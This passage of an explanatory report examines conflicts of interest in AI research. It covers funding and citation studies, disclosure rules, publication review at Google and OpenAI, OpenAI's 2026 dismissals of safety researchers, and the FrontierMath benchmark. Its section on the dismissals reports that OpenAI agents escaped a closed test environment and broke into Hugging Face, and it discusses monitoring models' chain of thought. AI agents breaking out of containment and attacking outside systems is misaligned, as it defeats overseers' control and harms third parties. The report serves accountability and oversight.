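| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
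| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies publish less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on errors, a harm that paying customers notice. Both groups publish very little on persuasion, flattery and addiction, in about equal proportion. Commercial interest may explain why companies publish so little on these subjects, but universities have no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see usage logs or reports of safety incidents, so academics may avoid these subjects because they lack the data. In that case, companies would influence the topics of university research mainly through their control of data, and less through grants.

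Some of the gap may come from the method. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, and these often contain tests of persuasion and misuse. The keyword search would miss a paper on lonely people who fall in love with chatbots unless its title or abstract used a word such as "addictive". It also did not cover Meta's own website. Several of the company counts are so small that a handful of missed papers would change the comparison.

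Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' concentration on alignment to commercial motives and to a school of thought that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks, and they regard the result as neglect of present harms. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the larger danger could conclude from the same figures that companies study the right thing. Counting topics cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on which risks matter most.

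### Which papers other researchers cite

Company papers also get more attention. In Strauss and colleagues' collection, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. In social media research, papers with industry ties had about twice the impact of other papers, counting academic citations, news stories and policy documents.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025) examines funding instead of authorship in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The researchers identified which funders were companies, using names that the Scopus database had extracted from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end.

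| Funding of the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians are the most useful numbers here because a few famous papers can inflate a mean. They show a real gap but not what causes it. Companies may pick strong researchers, or they may pay for datasets and software that other researchers later have to cite.

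Gnewuch and Ruas also state that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each. Dividing the h-index by the number of papers favours small groups. For example, if the most cited of 100 papers has 1,000 citations, the second 500, the third 333 and so on, the h-index is 31, which gives 31%. A random quarter of those papers would have an h-index of about 15 out of 25 papers, or 60%, even though its papers are no better.

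The evidence on insularity is weaker than the title suggests. Company-funded papers gave other company-funded papers about two percentage points more of their citations than the average across the three groups, but publicly funded and unfunded papers each favoured their own group even more. The recency bias is also small. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

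The data have two large gaps. Authors seldom acknowledge their salary as funding, so a paper written entirely by Google staff could count as unfunded. The leading developers also often publish on their own websites instead of at conferences.

### How to test for a funding effect

None of these counts compares the findings of researchers with and without industry ties on the same question. Studies in medicine have done so and found a modest funding effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave the equivalent test for social media to future work. The counts can't replace that test, because a company may have funded people who already held views convenient to it or already studied topics it likes.

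A test of whether industry ties are linked to findings in AI safety research would need a question that many teams have studied in several developers' models, such as whether safeguards stop a given kind of attack. One group of readers would use copies of the papers without names, affiliations or acknowledgements, and record whether each paper found that the safeguards failed. A second group would identify the authors' industry ties, including free model access, without seeing the results.

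Comparing a company's own models with a rival's would be most informative. In the invented figures below, some researchers have ties to developer A and none have ties to developer B.

| Researchers | Papers finding that A's safeguards failed | Papers finding that B's safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|
| With ties to A | 40% | 60% |
| Without ties | 55% | 60% |

Researchers with and without ties both find A's safeguards better than B's, but the gap is 20 points among those with ties and 5 points among those without. The extra 15 points indicate a funding effect. A general difference in outlook, such as tied researchers being more optimistic about every model, would affect A and B alike and so wouldn't change the gap.

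This would still not show that the money changed anyone's mind, since A may have chosen people who already admired its methods. A study could help separate these explanations by following the same researchers before and after they acquired an industry tie. Better still, a company with more applicants than grants could choose recipients by lottery, and someone outside the company could later compare what the winners and losers published.

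The obstacle is the small number of papers. To detect a 15-point difference of this kind reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold), a study would need about 340 results in each of the four cells, or roughly 1,350 in total. Strauss and colleagues collected only 1,178 papers, most of which do not measure the same thing. Papers that test several developers' models at once would help, because each would supply more than one result.

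### Undeclared ties and the rules for declaring them

Until someone runs such a test, readers have to judge for themselves how much weight to give a company tie, and they can do so only if they know about it. The 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* argued that lawmakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. According to Casper and colleagues, five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that the article did not mention. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.

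In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had affiliations besides their universities and were giving only their personal views, without naming the companies. Casper and colleagues, who oppose the article's argument, say that a policymaker might have read it very differently with that information. The ties do not make the argument wrong, but the authors were asking legislators to wait for more evidence, and companies that expect regulation can gain from a delay. Benchmarks raise the same problem. For example, OpenAI's funding of the mathematics test FrontierMath was initially undisclosed.

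Journals differ in what they ask authors to declare. Declarations cover three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, so the same author could have a conflict to declare at one journal and none at another. *Science* also asks about personal beliefs, including political and religious ones, that might interfere with an unbiased publication process. *Philosophy of Science* requires a competing-interest declaration from every author, according to its *Publishing ethics* page, but many philosophy journals have much weaker rules or none. Conferences can also have conflicts of interest. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, publishes a statement about its sponsorship, but Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that this does much to prevent unconscious bias among attendees.

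All these rules depend on authors to report honestly and to understand what counts. An invented case shows what a good disclosure would contain. In October 2026 an academic submits a paper on how well three developers' chatbots resist requests for help with fraud. One of the three, the fictional Halden AI, gave her free use of its models. She was an intern there in the summer of 2022, and she owns shares in its parent company. She could write:

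> This paper tests models from Halden AI and two other developers. Halden AI gave the author free use of its models, worth about $30,000 at list prices, and two weeks' access to one of them before its release. The author paid for the other developers' models from a university grant. Halden AI could read the draft for 14 days and ask the author to remove confidential information. It asked for one deletion, a description of its filtering software, and the author agreed. It did not choose the tests and could not stop publication. The author worked for Halden AI as a paid intern from June to August 2022. She owns shares in its parent company worth about $12,000, which she bought in 2024 and held throughout the study. She has had no other funding, employment, shares or free access from any company that develops AI models, and she has not discussed a future job with one.

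A more typical statement would be limited to thanking Halden AI for free credits in the acknowledgements. The internship ended just over four years before she submitted the paper, so it falls within the disclosure period at *Science* but not at *Nature* or *PNAS*. The amounts matter because $12,000 in shares is a stronger temptation than $200. Readers can learn from the sentence on the draft what power the company had and how the company used that power.

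The usual statement, "no competing interests", leaves readers unsure what the author counts as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that authors explain this, and they do so in their own paper. Two of them declare conference stays that Google and Meta paid for, and one mentions his part in a $50,000 Meta grant from which he received no money.

The statement does not remove the conflict, because the author would still gain if Halden AI's models did well. She could deal with that by selling the shares before starting, or by having a colleague with no ties score the chatbots' answers without knowing which company's model wrote them.

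### The philosophers' letter and its critics

In summer 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender circulated an open letter asking every philosophy journal to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. About 170 people had signed it by early July. O'Connor, who also co-wrote the 2026 count of social media papers, told *Science* that industry and philosophy had become far more connected in the previous five years, according to an interview excerpt in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

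According to Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), the letter asks authors to declare jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as former affiliations, unpaid work, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees. O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, argue that philosophy never developed such rules because so little private money used to reach it. Technology companies now pay for centres, fellowships and consulting in AI ethics. O'Connor and Callender call disclosure an easy first step and probably not the last.

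The word "first" worried Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company. He did not object to declaring that work, but he asked whether journals would later refuse papers by people like him, as some medical journals did with tobacco. Callender answered that the letter's only request was for transparency. He thought cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco, and mentioned measures between disclosure and cutting ties, such as the special review the University of California requires before accepting tobacco money.

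Patrick Lin, who also has industry ties, signed the letter but wanted to know where the duty to disclose would end. Conferences often pay for speakers' travel, and he said he could not reconstruct who had sponsored all his trips over twenty years. O'Connor replied that disclosing paid travel is normal. Callender recalled that drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas, but said he saw no fixed line. A reader, J.P. Loo, suggested a public register in which each academic would keep a running list of such benefits, so that authors would not have to repeat every trip in every paper.

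The fullest objection came from Victor Kumar in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). He accepts that authors should declare company funding, even for a philosophical argument that readers can check themselves, because they cannot see which questions an author ignored or which strong objections got only a sentence. But he opposes applying the rule to papers already published, thinks the clause on personal relationships is too broad, and thinks some failures to disclose call for a correction rather than a retraction.

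Kumar mainly objects that the letter addresses the wrong bias. He argues that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, and that journals and grant committees reward philosophers who find problems with it. Academics also have a grievance, he says, because chatbots have made teaching harder and may make their expertise less valuable. He considers the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and prioritizes social justice in its grants, a stronger influence than Google. (His essay discloses support from the John Templeton Foundation.) He thinks a few AI enthusiasts with company money make the field slightly more balanced.

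Callender replied that a small amount of biased work can have a large effect. Public and non-profit money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to cancer, and a handful of scientists did much to spread doubt about climate change because legislators and journalists kept citing them. This is a good answer to the claim that company funding is harmless because it supports only a small share of the work. It does not answer Kumar's point that other incentives also bias philosophers, which Kumar repeated in response. The letter calls for disclosure of all outside funding, so a journal that adopted its proposal would reveal a Mellon grant as well as one from Google. But no rule on funding would reveal the career advantage of writing papers that colleagues already agree with.

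### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Evidence from medicine suggests that commercial ties can influence people even when they are disclosed. Under a US law, the Sunshine Act, a public registry lists companies' gifts to doctors. The philosopher Mich Ciurria (2025) quotes a 2020 article by Lexchin and colleagues on research using these data, which found that even a meal worth less than $20 affected prescribing in favour of the company that paid for it. Without figures from before the registry, it is unclear whether disclosure reduced the effect. Hagendorff and Meding cite evidence suggesting that disclosure can even backfire.

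Disclosure makes other remedies possible, but only if someone acts on the information. Researchers could measure the funding effect in drug trials because they could find out who had paid for each trial. An editor who knows about an industry tie can ask someone independent to evaluate the paper, and a funding agency can direct its money to researchers without ties, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out. In social media research, more than half of the papers with ties did not disclose them, so editors and funders often lacked the information they needed to take these steps.

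Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is far too weak and prefer what medical ethicists call sequestration, which means ending or sharply reducing financial relationships between researchers and the industry they study. They concede that critical research on AI is close to impossible unless companies open up their systems, so academics who cut their ties could lose the means to do the work. They propose legislation to force companies to give unaffiliated researchers access. Disclosure is also limited because a statement of interests appears only with a published paper, and a company can stop its own researchers' papers before any journal sees them.

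## Publication and speech rules for researchers at Google and OpenAI

Technology companies usually review their employees' papers before publication, and some restrict what employees may say after they leave. Both practices can help protect trade secrets and customers' data, but staff at Google and OpenAI have accused their employers of using them to hold back embarrassing research or criticism.

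### The language-model paper at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. They warned that training ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could properly check training text gathered from so much of the internet, and that readers would mistake fluent sentences for understanding. Google had used a language model in its search engine since 2019, so the paper criticised a technology that already mattered to the company's main business.

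Gebru submitted the paper for internal review in October and received approval. In November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent an email to a group for women at Google criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said the group email fell short of what it expected from a manager.

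Gebru says that she offered to discuss a leaving date but did not resign, and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned after the company declined her conditions. He said that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters at Google answered that reviewers got a day's notice or less for nearly half of all papers.

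Dean's scientific objection had some merit. The paper cited an outside estimate of the carbon emissions from one elaborate way of designing and training a model. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Dean and colleagues calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high for Google's computers, because the outside researchers lacked details that only Google had. But this was an ordinary scientific disagreement. Google could have answered the paper in public, as it later did on this point, without asking its employees to withdraw it. A conference accepted the paper after its own peer review.

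Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Journalists reported that she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### Company review of publications

Google had made its review stricter before the dispute became public. Reuters reported in December 2020 (*Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*) that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", including face analysis, the oil industry, China, and systems that recommend content. Three employees said the rule dated from June. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal problems.

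One paper that Reuters examined was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses the next video on Google's YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that they should not hide from real challenges. A draft warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and its readers could not have known about the change.

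Later reports describe delayed papers more often than rewritten ones. In the April 2025 Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting at Google DeepMind and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses.

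A company has an obvious reason to keep its new methods from competitors for six months. The same embargo on a paper about a safety problem could do more harm, since other developers may have the same problem and users may face it in the meantime.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). People who knew the team's work said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer it also had to build solutions. OpenAI said the team did rigorous work and that hiring a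 chief economist had widened the team's scope.

Most of this evidence comes from leaked documents, unnamed employees and people who left unhappy, so it cannot show how often review changes or stops a paper. A company could settle the question by logging every submission, the decision and the reason, and letting an outsider read the log. If reviewers cleared 95 of 100 papers with favorable findings about the company's products but only 60 of 100 equally sound papers with unfavorable ones, they would be selecting papers by result.

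### OpenAI's terms for people who left

Many AI company employees receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages while they stay in the job. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose even their vested shares unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* and then in a second article based on the documents.

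Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, was one of the people affected. He refused to sign at a time when his vested shares were worth nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the first article that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He also said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within days, OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made them a matching promise.

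Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, anyone who signed had a strong reason to stay quiet, and outsiders could easily have mistaken that silence for satisfaction with the company's safety work. The terms also applied to former employees, who are not subject to internal publication review and are often the best-informed critics who no longer need permission to speak.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks, and not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. The lack of detail made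 their warning hard to assess, although they were partly protesting against confidentiality agreements.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

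Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two safety researchers at OpenAI, worked on the company's investigation. Before joining OpenAI, they had led a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. People can read these notes for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and the paper urged developers to preserve them. OpenAI later dismissed both researchers and a third, Jasmine Wang, who was a programme manager on its safety team.

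*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report that ran in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. That summer, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

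OpenAI agreed to let the evaluator METR investigate the break-in. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not see enough. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak corresponded with him over OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

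On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to delete automatically.

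About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. The company's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full.

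| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the dismissals | They had pressed for safety measures and worked closely with outside safety groups | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, and their safety concerns played no part |
| Confidential information | They never gave any to anyone outside the company, and they were not the source for The Information | They mishandled it, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
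| Signal | Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and self-deleting messages are a common security precaution | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and did not act on her request to end it; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

Both sides accept that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, that Korbak dealt with METR for OpenAI, and that researchers used Signal. They also agree on the letter's main recommendations, which were to bring outside evaluators into the company, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let staff discuss safety with outside experts.

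The stated reasons for the dismissals are not fully consistent. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. But according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI told Fortune about a "pattern of misconduct" without linking the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to the executive's email as the reason, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with that access, but it has not said so.

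Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without OpenAI's evidence. The research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and said they generally keep employment matters private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts the company's account because of its record but accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself. The deleted messages might have supported either account. The researchers' suspicion would look much stronger if the other employees OpenAI questioned had contacted outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs.

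OpenAI had a conflict of interest in this decision, whether or not the decision was justified. METR was examining a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI decided whether its employee had been too open with METR. An independent investigator could have reviewed the evidence confidentially and said publicly whether it supported the dismissals.

The dismissals may discourage other researchers even if they were justified. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The letter asked OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with outside safety groups. If employees knew, for example, that they could show an evaluator the agents' logs but not the model's design, they would not have to guess what was allowed, and the company could fairly discipline anyone who broke the rule.

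OpenAI had previously fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in April 2024. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage and received an official warning for it. The two cases have similarities, but in both, most of the public detail comes from the people who lost their jobs.

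### Congress and California ask for evidence

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

The lawmakers' letter also provided stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the dismissals do. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claim, based on a New York Times article, that two employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, executives put the release schedule ahead of a specific safety warning. The lawmakers said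 that OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI had already called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. Bonta also accused the company of obstructing his investigation. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he said it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

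On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators. The dismissed researchers had feared that the company would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. Some former OpenAI safety researchers, however, called the new terms unacceptable.

### How shares affect judgements of risk

OpenAI no longer threatens to take vested shares from its critics, but paying employees in shares still creates a conflict of interest for those who judge whether a model is safe. Suppose an engineer at the fictional Halden AI has to advise on a release. She has 10,000 unvested shares, which she will receive if she stays for another year. She expects each share to be worth $120 if Halden releases the model and all goes well, $60 if the model causes a serious accident, and $95 if Halden delays. She thinks there is a 10% chance of an accident.

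- If Halden releases the model, her shares are worth 0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × $60 = $114 each on average, or $1.14 million in total.
- If Halden delays, they are worth $95 each, or $950,000 in total.

She therefore gains $190,000 on average from a release. She profits from a release unless the chance of an accident is about 42% or higher, because 120 − 60p equals 95 when p is about 0.42. Even if an accident made the shares worthless, she would gain from a release at any risk below about 21%. The people an accident would hurt might want Halden to wait even at a risk of 1%.

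Share pay gives employees a financial reason to avoid disasters, but only in proportion to the company's losses, which may be far smaller than the public's. The calculation therefore weakens a common defence of share pay, that it makes employees careful.

Unvested shares also make objecting costly. If the engineer thinks insisting on a delay creates a 5% chance of being fired before her shares vest, objecting costs her a further $47,500 on average (5% of $950,000).

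One remedy is to pay safety reviewers entirely in cash. Halden could offer the engineer $1 million over the same year, whatever it decides about the release. She would still depend on Halden for her job, but she would no longer gain from a particular answer. But cash is expensive for a young company, and good researchers might prefer other teams because safety staff would miss out if the shares rose.

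Employees can also promise to give their shares away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If the engineer made a binding pledge of 80%, her gain from the release would fall from $190,000 to $38,000. The other $152,000 would go to causes she cares about, so she would still have a reason to want a high share price. The pledge has to be binding, for example through a transfer to a charitable fund, because she could abandon an informal promise just when the shares became valuable.

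Recusal means people with a large financial stake take no part in the decision. US law requires this of federal officials in matters that affect their own finances. It exempts small holdings, such as up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares for many decisions. An AI company could not easily copy the rule, because most of its experts own shares worth far more than that. It could instead let them present the evidence and leave the decision to people without shares. Those people would know less about the model and rely on what the experts told them, so some of the bias could remain.

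Employees who hold shares can reasonably say that many of them speak out anyway. According to Wang, 1,386 people signed a petition in summer 2026 asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of the staff at leading AI companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that employees of the two companies later told Axios that unreleased models were too dangerous to release and that they feared their leaders would put profit first. Anthropic answered that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

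This shows that some employees who own shares still speak out. But signing a petition with a thousand colleagues or speaking anonymously to a reporter is much less risky for an employee than blocking a particular release under her own name. The petition's signers also asked the government to slow all the companies at once, which would hurt one company's share price less than delaying that company alone.

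### What whistleblower law covers

Employees who report a danger have uneven legal protection. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, a banker who reports fraud to the financial regulator is protected, and the regulator's rules forbid employers to block such reports with confidentiality agreements.

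Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, give the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that person. Most state laws also require a violation of the law, although New York's is broader.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The danger must come from a "catastrophic" risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules. A warning that an agent might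 break into another company's servers, or that a test has no proper monitoring, could fall short of the catastrophic threshold.

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, and the company could not force them to take a retaliation claim to private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest bill so far but think it does not address some of the pressures on AI employees.

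Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would clearly have covered everything the three OpenAI researchers did. Both protect reports to the government and to the appropriate people inside a company. They don't clearly protect conversations with outside researchers or non-profit evaluators, even those who understand the problem better than any official does. Lawmakers have a reason for this limit, because a right to show company secrets to any outsider would be easy to abuse. But they could extend protection to reports made to named evaluators that have agreed to keep secrets.

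Dismissed employees usually find the employer's motive the hardest thing to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot check. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over internal messages.

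In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither the bill nor the amendment becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

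## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Confidentiality terms can bind a developer's suppliers as well as its staff. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, to write a mathematics test called FrontierMath, and the contract stopped Epoch from naming its client. The public learned of OpenAI's funding on the day the company announced a record score on the test.

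A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to score and compare AI models. The scores mean little unless the tasks and answers stay secret. A model trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Secrecy also stops a developer from repeatedly running the test while building a model and keeping whichever changes raise the score. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not danger, but people use such scores to judge how fast AI is advancing and how urgent precautions are.

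### The commission

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and later explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, and also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

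Epoch paid mathematicians to write the problems and asked them to handle the problems very carefully. One of its contractors, who uses the name Meemi, described the arrangements in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements and were instructed not to email about the problems. Meemi believed that most of them expected Epoch to keep the answers private and run every test itself. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, without saying which, and had told many of them nothing about the funding.

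The contract only partly explains this. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who paid and what data OpenAI could see. Epoch AI then clarified that it could have told contributors the sponsor was an AI company. Readers of Meemi's post guessed that nobody at Epoch had the job of telling contributors, or that Epoch feared some would refuse to take part.

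Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only shortly before 20 December. On that day OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and said it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. About seven hours earlier, by Meemi's estimate, Epoch had posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. The four previous versions did not mention the company. Epoch confirmed only in January 2025, after Meemi's post, that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

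Besiroglu apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a "non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". He also said that OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only in a "verbal agreement". He mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check the company's claims. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing that set. He personally believed the 25% score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet.

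In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Marcus wanted the company to say whether it had trained on the benchmark's material directly or indirectly. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all".

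### Two scores for the same model

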